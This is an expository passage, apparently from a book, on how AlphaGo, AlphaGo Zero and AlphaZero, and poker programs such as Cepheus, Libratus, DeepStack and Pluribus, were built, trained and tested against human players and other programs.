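AlphaGo evaluated positions with both old and new methods, averaging the result *z* of one fast playout with the value network's prediction *v*. If the value network predicted 0.4 but the playout ended in a loss (−1), the simulation counted as −0.3. Because the networks were slow, AlphaGo sent a position to the policy network only after about 40 visits. Until then, it used rough probabilities from a simpler, pattern-based formula.

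### How AlphaGo learned

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's components in stages. They first spent three weeks training a 13-layer policy network to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. They also trained a much cruder policy for the playouts, which was right only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

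The next stage was reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards instead of from correct answers. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the copy's moves a little more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The mix of opponents kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version, the danger Tesauro had pointed out. After one day of training, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

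The value network learned to predict who would win when this stronger policy network played both sides. The team first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, and the two errors came out almost equal, at about 0.23. To add variety, the team had each game include one completely random move just before the chosen position.

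The match program used the original policy network, which imitated people, to suggest moves. The reinforcement-learning version played better on its own but worked worse inside the search, which needs several candidate moves to compare. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo still relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Besides training on the KGS games, it took hand-coded facts as inputs, such as how many empty points surround each group of stones, and its playout policy used small hand-designed patterns.

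Silver and colleagues then removed components one at a time and let the resulting programs play each other at five seconds a move on one machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
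| Playouts only, with search | 1,457 |

The 2016 program was stronger than Crazy Stone with any two of its three components, but not with only one. Removing the playouts weakened it more than removing the value network did, so it still depended heavily on the method of 2006. Silver and colleagues suggested that the two complement each other because the value network approximates the results of strong but slow play, while the playouts score weaker play exactly.

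### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with much less thinking time, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count. Fan held the second-lowest professional rank, so the 8–2 total suggested that AlphaGo was strong but not yet superhuman.

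In the five months before the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind enlarged AlphaGo's policy and value networks. It trained the value network on quick games that the full program played using search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. It then used the stronger program to generate new games and repeated the process several times. In Seoul, AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

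The match became famous for two moves. The first was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play one. According to a Manning book on programming Go, the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, took the stone off the demonstration board and checked that he had the right move. Lee spent 12 minutes on his reply.

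DeepMind later said that the policy network had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's selection rule could still lead the search to it. With a *c* of 5, the value used in the version that played Fan Hui, the bonus for such a move reaches 0.5 after a million visits. Okun, reporting for American Go players from a DeepMind event in 2017, put the speed of the version that played Lee at 100,000 moves a second, so a long search was enough for AlphaGo to try the move. The policy network had learned from human games that people do not play this move, but good evaluations of the positions that followed outweighed its low probability and kept the search exploring it.

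In the fourth game, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, a wedge between its stones in the centre. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply around move 87. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, explained afterwards that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation. The same formula causes this weakness, because a search that closely follows P examines unlikely moves late and briefly. An opponent who finds a strong one can lead the program into positions it has barely examined.

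In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master, the version that had won 60 online games in a row that January. He lost the first game by half a point, but that margin is weak evidence that the game was close. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, not scores, so its training did not favor large wins over small ones. Okun reported that Master used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee.

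### AlphaGo Zero

Master already used most of AlphaGo Zero's training method, but its training had begun with human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started with only the rules. The paper, by Silver and colleagues, describes one network in place of two. The network took as input the positions of the stones over the last eight moves and whose turn it was, and it produced move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*. AlphaGo Zero used no hand-coded features and no playouts.

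The main change was to use the search as the teacher. In each position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of the visits each move received. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search visited A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The search looked ahead and the network did not, so the shares of 0.25 and 0.75 are probably better than the network's first guess, and they became its training target. The winner of the game became the target for *v*. The training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce

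(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is a move's share of the visits, and the sum runs over all moves (a further small term discourages large weights). For moves A and B the sum contributes 0.81 at first, and 0.56 once *p* matches the visit shares. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets, and so on.

This gives much more precise feedback than the reinforcement learning of 2016, which encouraged every move AlphaGo's policy network had made in a game it won, including the blunders. AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for each position. Its training also includes the randomness that Tesauro recommended. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves at random with probabilities proportional to their visits, instead of always playing the most visited one, and it mixed random noise into the network's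 probabilities at the start of every search.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups would survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It learned standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners learn almost at once.

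A second run trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games. This version beat Master 89–11. The ratings below come from games played at five seconds a move.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that played Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes, at the start | 4,858 |
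| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

Search added more than 2,100 Elo points to the finished program's rating, even though the network had trained for 40 days to imitate that search. Without search, the best Go network of 2017 was slightly weaker than the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the gain to the program no longer being held back by the limits of human knowledge. The best evidence for this is a controlled comparison in which the team trained an identical network on the KGS games. That network predicted 54% of professional moves correctly, against 49% for the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The 89–11 win over Master is weaker evidence, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and in the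 use of playouts.

Better network design also made the program much stronger. When the team trained four kinds of network on the same games, switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The rise from the version that played Lee to AlphaGo Zero therefore does not show how much human data had held the program back, because part of it came from advances in image recognition.

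### What AlphaGo took from chess

AlphaGo used Shannon's basic plan of tree search plus an evaluation function, and in his terms it is a type B program. Chess programmers had moved away from the type B design because it missed too many good moves. AlphaGo's policy network was a much better rule for choosing moves, and its selection formula made mistakes less serious by postponing unlikely moves instead of discarding them.

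Averaging also replaced minimax. A learned evaluation is sometimes badly wrong about one position, and minimax can carry that error to the top of the tree. Averaging over many positions reduces the error's effect, but the average reacts slowly when a single reply changes the outcome, as it did after Lee's 78th move.

AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue in how it evaluated positions. It learned what a good Go position looks like without anyone writing it down, and it needed neither an opening book nor a grandmaster like Joel Benjamin to find its mistakes. Arthur Samuel had used self-play to learn an evaluation for checkers decades earlier, and Tesauro had done the same for backgammon. Their programs used learning to improve the evaluation and then searched with it. AlphaGo Zero also fed the results of the search back into the learning.

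AlphaGo Zero lends support to the single-line view because little in it is specific to Go. Silver and colleagues listed everything that would need replacing for another game of the same type: the rules and scoring, the 19×19 grid that shapes the network's input, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* described a version adapted to those two games.

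## Poker to 2019: computing strategies that cannot be exploited

Deep Blue and AlphaGo chose moves by scoring the positions that might follow. In poker, a situation has no fixed score for a search to use, because the value of a bet depends on how the player would have bet with other cards, as the bluffing example in the first section showed.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows what goes wrong. The loser pays $1 when paper beats rock, but $2 when scissors wins or loses. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every choice averages zero against that mix. Rock loses $1 in 40% of rounds and wins $2 in 20%, paper wins $1 in 40% and loses $2 in 20%, and scissors wins $2 in 40% and loses $2 in 40%.

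Suppose Ann writes down her choice first, and Bob chooses without seeing it. A program choosing for Ann could look one move ahead and score each option by assuming that Bob replies with the equilibrium mix. All three options score zero, so the program may as well always play rock, and Bob can then win $1 a round by always playing paper. Looking one move further, as a chess program would, doesn't help, because the program would then let Bob reply as if he had seen Ann's choice. Rock would be worth −1 and paper and scissors −2, so the program would again always play rock. Brown and Sandholm (2019) make the same point with ordinary rock-paper-scissors in their paper on Pluribus.

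Until 2016 the strongest poker programs mostly avoided the problem by computing a strategy for the whole game before play began.

### Learning from regret

The main algorithm for computing such strategies grew out of a rule called regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. After each round, a player calculates each option's regret, which is how much more that option would have won than the player actually did. The player adds up each option's regrets from all rounds so far and chooses the next move with probabilities proportional to the totals, treating negative totals as zero.

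Suppose you play ordinary rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, and you lose $1 by playing rock against paper. Paper would have tied, $1 better, and scissors would have won, $2 better. Your regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2, and you next play them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If your opponent now plays rock, that mix loses a third of a dollar on average. Rock would have done 1/3 better, paper 4/3 better and scissors 2/3 worse. The total regrets become 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next mix is 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3.

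The mix swings back and forth and may be easy to beat at any moment, but the average of all the mixes improves. If two players both use regret matching in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average mixes approach an equilibrium. To see why, suppose Ann has won an average of *v* per round, and neither player could have done more than a small amount ε better per round with any one fixed strategy. Then no strategy earns Ann more than *v* + ε against Bob's average mix, and no strategy of Bob's holds Ann's average mix below *v* − ε. If both play their averages, Ann gets at least *v* − ε, so she can't gain more than 2ε by switching. The same holds for Bob. Regret matching pushes ε towards zero as the rounds add up.

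### From one decision to a whole game

A poker strategy has to cover every hand and every sequence of bets, so even a small game has an enormous number of possible strategies. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 decision points but more than 10⁸⁶ fixed strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). No computer can keep a regret total for each one. In the 1990s Daphne Koller and others found a much more compact way to represent these games, but in 1997 Koller and Avi Pfeffer still thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

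In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can keep a separate total for each action at each decision point instead. They called their algorithm counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Two copies of a strategy play each other over and over, starting at random. After *T* rounds, the regret for action *a* at decision point *I* is

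R(I, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ π(I) · [u(I, a) − u(I)]

Here u(I) is what the player would win on average from that point with the current strategy, and u(I, a) is the same if the player always chose *a* there. The weight π(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to *I*, supposing the player does everything possible to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part. If the formula also counted the player's own probability of getting there, a strategy that currently folds a hand early would never find out what the hand could have earned later. The next strategy follows from regret matching at each decision point:

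next probability of *a* = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

R⁺ is the regret with negative values set to zero, and the sum runs over all actions *b*. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.

In the bluffing example from the first section, the pot holds $100 and a player with a hopeless hand can bet $100. Suppose the opponent calls 40% of the time. A bluff then wins $100 in 60% of cases and loses $100 in 40%, an average gain of $20, while giving up wins nothing. If the player currently bluffs 10% of the time, the hand earns $2 on average, so the regret is +18 for bluffing and −2 for giving up. With a weight of 0.05, the algorithm adds 0.9 to one total and subtracts 0.1 from the other, and the player bluffs more. Once bluffs make up more than a third of the bets, the opponent's regret for not calling starts to grow. On average, the two strategies settle where one bet in three is a bluff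 and the opponent calls half the time. The program learns to bluff without being told to. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed Libratus and Pluribus with Noam Brown, told Communications of the ACM that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon" that emerges from these algorithms.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at all the decision points, so driving each of those down is enough. Overall regret after *T* rounds is at most

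Δ · N · √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the largest win and the largest loss, *N* is the number of the player's decision points and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies must therefore approach an equilibrium. The memory CFR needs grows only in proportion to the number of decision points, whereas the earlier methods needed memory that grew with its square.

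### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Plain CFR is slow to return to an action that has done badly. If the action's total regret is −100 and it then starts to gain +1 a round, the algorithm doesn't play it for another 100 rounds. In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, Tammelin (2014) proposed resetting every negative total to zero, so the action comes back into use at once. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn instead of together, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In Tammelin's tests on simple poker games, CFR+ reached the same precision as plain CFR more than ten times as fast.

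Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to produce Cepheus, the program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015. Treating equivalent suits alike cut the game from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points to 1.38 × 10¹³, still about a thousand times more than anyone had handled before. Storing the values it computed would have taken 262 terabytes, but CFR+ produces many zeros, which helped the team compress the data to about 11 terabytes. The computation ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores and went through the entire game 1,579 times.

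Bowling and colleagues calculated that the resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand in the full, unsimplified game. To show how small that is, they imagined an opponent who always makes the best possible reply and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. Over those 61 million or so hands, luck can still shift the average by about 1 mbb per hand, so even this opponent would have roughly a one in 20 chance of finishing behind.

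Cepheus also settled some arguments among poker players. The dealer, who acts last in most rounds, has an advantage of 87.7 to 89.7 mbb per hand. Calling instead of raising as the first action ("limping") is almost always wrong, and Cepheus does it 0.06% of the time. It also plays more weak hands than most people do when it is not the dealer.

### Simplifying no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to go through even once. Researchers therefore solved a smaller, similar game, a method called abstraction.

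Card abstraction treats similar hands as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues used it for limit hold'em in 2007, sorting hands into ten groups per betting round by the average of their squared chance of winning. This separates hands that the plain average would group together. A hand with a 50% chance of winning whatever cards come scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to become unbeatable or worthless scores 0.5. Both win half the time, but the player holding the second hand will later know whether to bet or fold. Bet abstraction leaves out most possible bet sizes. A program might consider only bets of half the pot, the whole pot and everything the player has.

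A strategy that is nearly unexploitable in a simplified game can be far more exploitable in the full game. The strategy that Zinkevich and colleagues computed had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb per hand in the simplified game it was designed for. The Alberta group used a variant of CFR to build Hyperborean 2007. Four years later, the group found a way to calculate exploitability in the full game, and the program's was 298 mbb per hand.

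Bet sizes cause the most trouble in no-limit games, because opponents can bet amounts that the program has no strategy for. Suppose the pot is $100 and the program has strategies for bets of $100 and $200. If an opponent bets $150 and the program treats it as $100, it calls half the time when it should call only 40% of the time. An opponent who makes this bet only with unbeatable hands then collects an average of $75 from the program's calls instead of $60.

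In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested how bad the weaknesses were with a simple attack called local best response. The attacking program knows the exact probabilities in its target's strategy and picks good replies while assuming that nobody will bet again. Three leading programs from the annual computer poker competition lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand to it, compared with 750 for folding every hand. They also tested a strategy that distinguished all the cards but used only a few bet sizes, and it lost 2,403 mbb per hand, so rounding bets was enough by itself to cause large losses.

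Human players can't see a program's probabilities, and their results were less extreme. In 2015 professionals beat Claudico, a program of this type, by 91 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 80,000 hands.

### Libratus: solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus starts from a strategy for a simplified version of the game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. They computed it with a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game. The blueprint is detailed for the first two betting rounds but coarse for the last two. In the final round, it sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. When play reaches the third round, Libratus computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand, called a subgame, and considers every possible hand separately. This step is called subgame solving.

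The obvious way to do this, which researchers call unsafe, is to assume that the opponent has been following the blueprint, work out which hands they are likely to hold, and find the best strategy against those. If the blueprint has the opponent often making a certain bet with weak hands, the new strategy will call that bet freely, and a real opponent can exploit this by making the bet only with strong hands.

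A safe method prevents this by giving the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame. Suppose that under the blueprint the opponent would win $50 on average from this point with a strong hand and lose $30 with a weak one. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent can either accept that average result and stop, or play on. If the new strategy let the strong hand win $70, the opponent would always play on with it, and the program would do worse in the modified game. The solution therefore keeps each hand at or near its blueprint value, so an opponent gains little or nothing by changing which hands reach the subgame.

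Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on smaller versions of hold'em, for which they could calculate exploitability exactly.

| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method produced the least exploitable strategy in the small game, but in the large one its strategy was almost ten times as exploitable as the one played without subgame solving. The safe method cut exploitability by more than a factor of four every time. Even so, Libratus uses the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reaches the third round, because the method often works well and needs less stored information.

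After the first two betting rounds, Libratus also solves a new subgame whenever an opponent makes a bet that is not in its abstraction. In a small test game, rounding such bets to the nearest known size gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb per hand, and solving a new subgame each time reduced it to 119. In full no-limit hold'em, the blueprint alone was about even with Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition. With subgame solving, Libratus beat it by 63 mbb per hand. In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly follows the blueprint and rounds unusual bets. Each night during its match against professionals, it computed responses to about three bet sizes, chosen because its opponents had used them often and its strategy covered them poorly.

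### DeepStack: an evaluation function for hidden cards

DeepStack, which the Alberta group developed with researchers in Prague, has no blueprint. It computes a new strategy for each decision and then discards it. To stay consistent between decisions, it stores only two lists. One gives the probability that its own strategy would have reached this point with each possible hand. The other estimates how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. These estimates limit what the opponent can gain, much as the alternative payoffs do in safe subgame solving, so DeepStack doesn't need to guess what the opponent holds.

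Early in a hand, solving to the end would take far too long, so DeepStack looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and then uses a neural network. The network takes the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' possible hands, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold, rather than one score for the position. The shared information together with the probabilities is called a public belief state.

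In the doubled-stakes game, a network like this would take Ann's whole mix as its input. It would return 0 for 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and −1 for always playing rock. An equal mix would score −1/3, because Bob can reply with rock, which wins $2 against scissors and loses only $1 to paper. With these scores, a program looking one move ahead can find the equilibrium.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. They generated 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card, with random probabilities for the players' hands. Solving these with CFR+ took 175 core-years. They trained one network on the solutions, used its values to solve another million situations after the third shared card, and trained a second network on those. During play, DeepStack took about three seconds per action on one gaming graphics card, while its human opponents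 averaged 15 seconds.

The local best response attack that had won thousands of mbb per hand from other programs lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack avoids the weaknesses of abstraction, but a stronger attack might expose other weaknesses.

DeepStack, whose development Bowling led, qualifies his remark that techniques for perfect-information games don't work when information is hidden. Like AlphaGo, it looks ahead a limited distance and then applies a learned evaluation. The idea that a position has a value of its own did not carry over, but the rest of the plan worked once the researchers changed what the network evaluates. Researchers later took this combination of search and learned evaluation much further in programs such as ReBeL.

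### Pluribus and the matches against professionals

Pluribus plays with up to six players, and Brown and Sandholm thought that DeepStack's networks would take too much computation with so many hidden hands. They found a way to look ahead that takes less. When the search reaches its limit, it lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that lean toward folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan then scores badly, because some player will choose the continuation that exploits it, just as an opponent would switch to paper against someone who always plays rock. Before each decision, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

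The three programs played these matches against people. The win rates for DeepStack and Pluribus are corrected for luck with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from the cards and the program's own random choices.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb per hand) | Evidence against luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, Nov.–Dec. 2016 | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 44,852 | 486 | over 20 standard errors |
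| Libratus, Jan. 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, one copy against five people | 13 professionals | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
| Pluribus, five copies against one person | 2 professionals | 10,000 | 32 | p = 0.014 |

DeepStack has the highest win rate but not the strongest claim to be superhuman, because its results don't show that it could beat the best players, only that it could beat strong professionals. Its opponents signed up through the International Federation of Poker and called themselves professionals, but as Brown and Sandholm point out, they did not specialise in the two-player game. Only 11 of the 33 finished the agreed 3,000 hands, and only the top three of those won prizes, the largest 5,000 Canadian dollars. DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. It led the other by 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error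 of 119.

Libratus met that standard. Over 20 days it beat Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with no correction for luck. The four were able to look for its weaknesses together throughout the match.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. In one experiment, it played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million playing poker. They split $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25, so a player who was only their equal would have done as well about once in 36 tries. In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its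 own. If the two experiments count as independent, the chance that an equal player would do this well in both is about one in 2,500. Pluribus was therefore very probably better than these professionals, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Pluribus also needed little computing power. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of cloud computing. During play it ran on two processors, while Libratus had used 100. Better search and a faster version of CFR reduced the computation needed. This counts against a simple form of the single-line view, in which progress comes mainly from larger computers.

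### What the guarantees cover

An exact equilibrium strategy for two-player hold'em can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. No program has one, so it matters how close each program comes and how we can tell.

For Cepheus the answer is a number, 0.986 mbb per hand. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a no-limit strategy, so for Libratus and DeepStack the guarantees are theorems with conditions. If Libratus's estimates of what the opponent can win with each hand are off by at most Δ, safe subgame solving gives a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the best one that keeps the rest of the blueprint. But nobody knows Δ for the full game, and the one unsafe step per hand falls outside the theorem. DeepStack's exploitability is less than

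k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error of its networks, *T* is the number of rounds of CFR and the two *k*s are constants of the game. That theorem assumes that DeepStack considers every possible bet. In practice it considers only a few, to save time, and Moravčík and colleagues say that this voids the guarantee. So the case that these programs are hard to exploit rests partly on proofs about idealised versions, and partly on small test games and on attacks that failed.

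Pluribus has no such guarantee, even in theory. The argument that regret matching leads to an equilibrium relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, which fails when money can also go to a third player. No efficient algorithm is known for finding an equilibrium with three or more players, and finding one might not help.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players on a clock face are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and also at 2, 6 and 10, or at 3, 7 and 11. If Ann picks 12 from the first arrangement, Bob picks 2 from the second and a third player picks 11 from the last, they end up bunched together, because choices from different equilibria don't necessarily form an equilibrium. Mixing equilibria does no harm when there are two players with opposed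 interests, but it can with more players. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal for six-player poker and aimed to beat strong people consistently. Pluribus reached that goal with methods from the two-player theory, although the theory's proof doesn't extend to six players.

All these methods also need a game whose rules and payoffs are known. Koller told Communications of the ACM that the techniques would probably not work in a real world "rife with 'unknown unknowns'", but Sandholm thought he had found practical problems they could solve, and had founded two companies to work on them.

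### Does equilibrium play waste weak opponents?

Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Poker programs that aim for equilibrium have a milder form of the same problem. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play about two million hands against each of several older programs whose exploitability they knew.

| Opponent | What a perfectly prepared player would win (mbb per hand) | What Cepheus won |
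|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what was available. It still won, because poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, has many actions that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, such as calling with hands that should fold. It won more against visitors to the group's website. The best fifth of those who had played at least 500 hands lost 87 mbb per hand, more than the 50 that professionals hope to win from weaker players.

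The objection is right about profit. A player who wants to earn as much as possible at a table of beginners should not play like Cepheus, and Sandholm has said that programs like his probably don't win the most they could from weak opponents. But taking advantage of an opponent's habit means leaving the equilibrium, which lets the opponent take advantage of you. In rock-paper-scissors, someone might play rock for an hour to tempt you into always playing paper, then switch to scissors. Learning an opponent's habits also takes a great many hands. Even after 100,000 hands of limit hold'em, chance can move the average result by 31 mbb per hand in either direction, which is more than Cepheus won from any program in the table. For these reasons, Pluribus plays one fixed strategy, and Libratus used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy instead of looking for mistakes in theirs.

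## One learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and what became of the older engines, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Chess looked like a difficult case. AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns at every point of the board. This suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and stones mostly affect their neighbours. In chess, pawns move only forwards, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games end in draws. Shogi has a larger board than chess, and players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

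### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero predicted the expected result of a game, counting a draw as halfway between a win and a loss, while AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of winning. AlphaGo Zero had trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. A chess position makes no sense when turned on its side, so AlphaZero didn't use them, even in Go. A new AlphaGo Zero network had to win 55% of its test games against the previous best before it could generate training games, but AlphaZero kept updating a single network and always played with the latest version. It used the same search settings for all three games, whereas DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings for Go.

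Some parts of AlphaZero remained specific to each game. It needed the rules, which it used during the search to work out each new position and to recognise the end of a game. Its network took in the position as a stack of grids called planes, each the size of the board. In chess, one plane marked the squares where the player to move had a knight, another marked the opponent's knights, and the other pieces were marked in the same way. Each of the last eight positions took up 14 planes, and seven more planes recorded facts such as castling rights. People also designed a way to number the possible moves in each game, though in chess and shogi a plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength, with slightly slower training.

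The only search setting that differed between games was α, which controls how random noise spreads over the move probabilities. AlphaZero inherited this noise from AlphaGo Zero. A small α puts most of the noise on a few random moves. DeepMind made α smaller for games with more legal moves, because noise spread evenly over the hundreds of legal moves in Go would be too weak to make the search try any of them.

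| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network chooses among | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Noise setting α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours and the shogi engine Elmo, that year's computer champion, in less than two. It then played a 100-game match against the best available program in each game, at one minute a move.

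| Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days of training (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

These scores correspond to leads of about 100, 400 and 70 Elo points. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. Only the method was general, because AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game.

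### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend more time on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made that useless. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already scored, which would fill within seconds at 70 million positions a second. Stockfish 8 was also a year old, and it played without the opening book that engines normally use in competitions. The hardware was hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs that Stockfish could not have used. DeepMind published only ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero.

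The full paper, published in Science in December 2018, answered most of these objections. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame databases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it still won when Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time.

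The question about hardware remained, and AlphaZero's margin was smaller than in the first match. It scored 57.5%, a lead of about 50 Elo points instead of 100, though longer games also produce more draws. Stockfish then improved while still using a hand-written evaluation function instead of a neural network. By January 2020, its developers rated version 11 as 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. An engine's gains against its own older versions tend to shrink against other opponents, but 150 points is three times AlphaZero's lead in the second match, so Stockfish 11 may well have been as strong as the 2018 AlphaZero.

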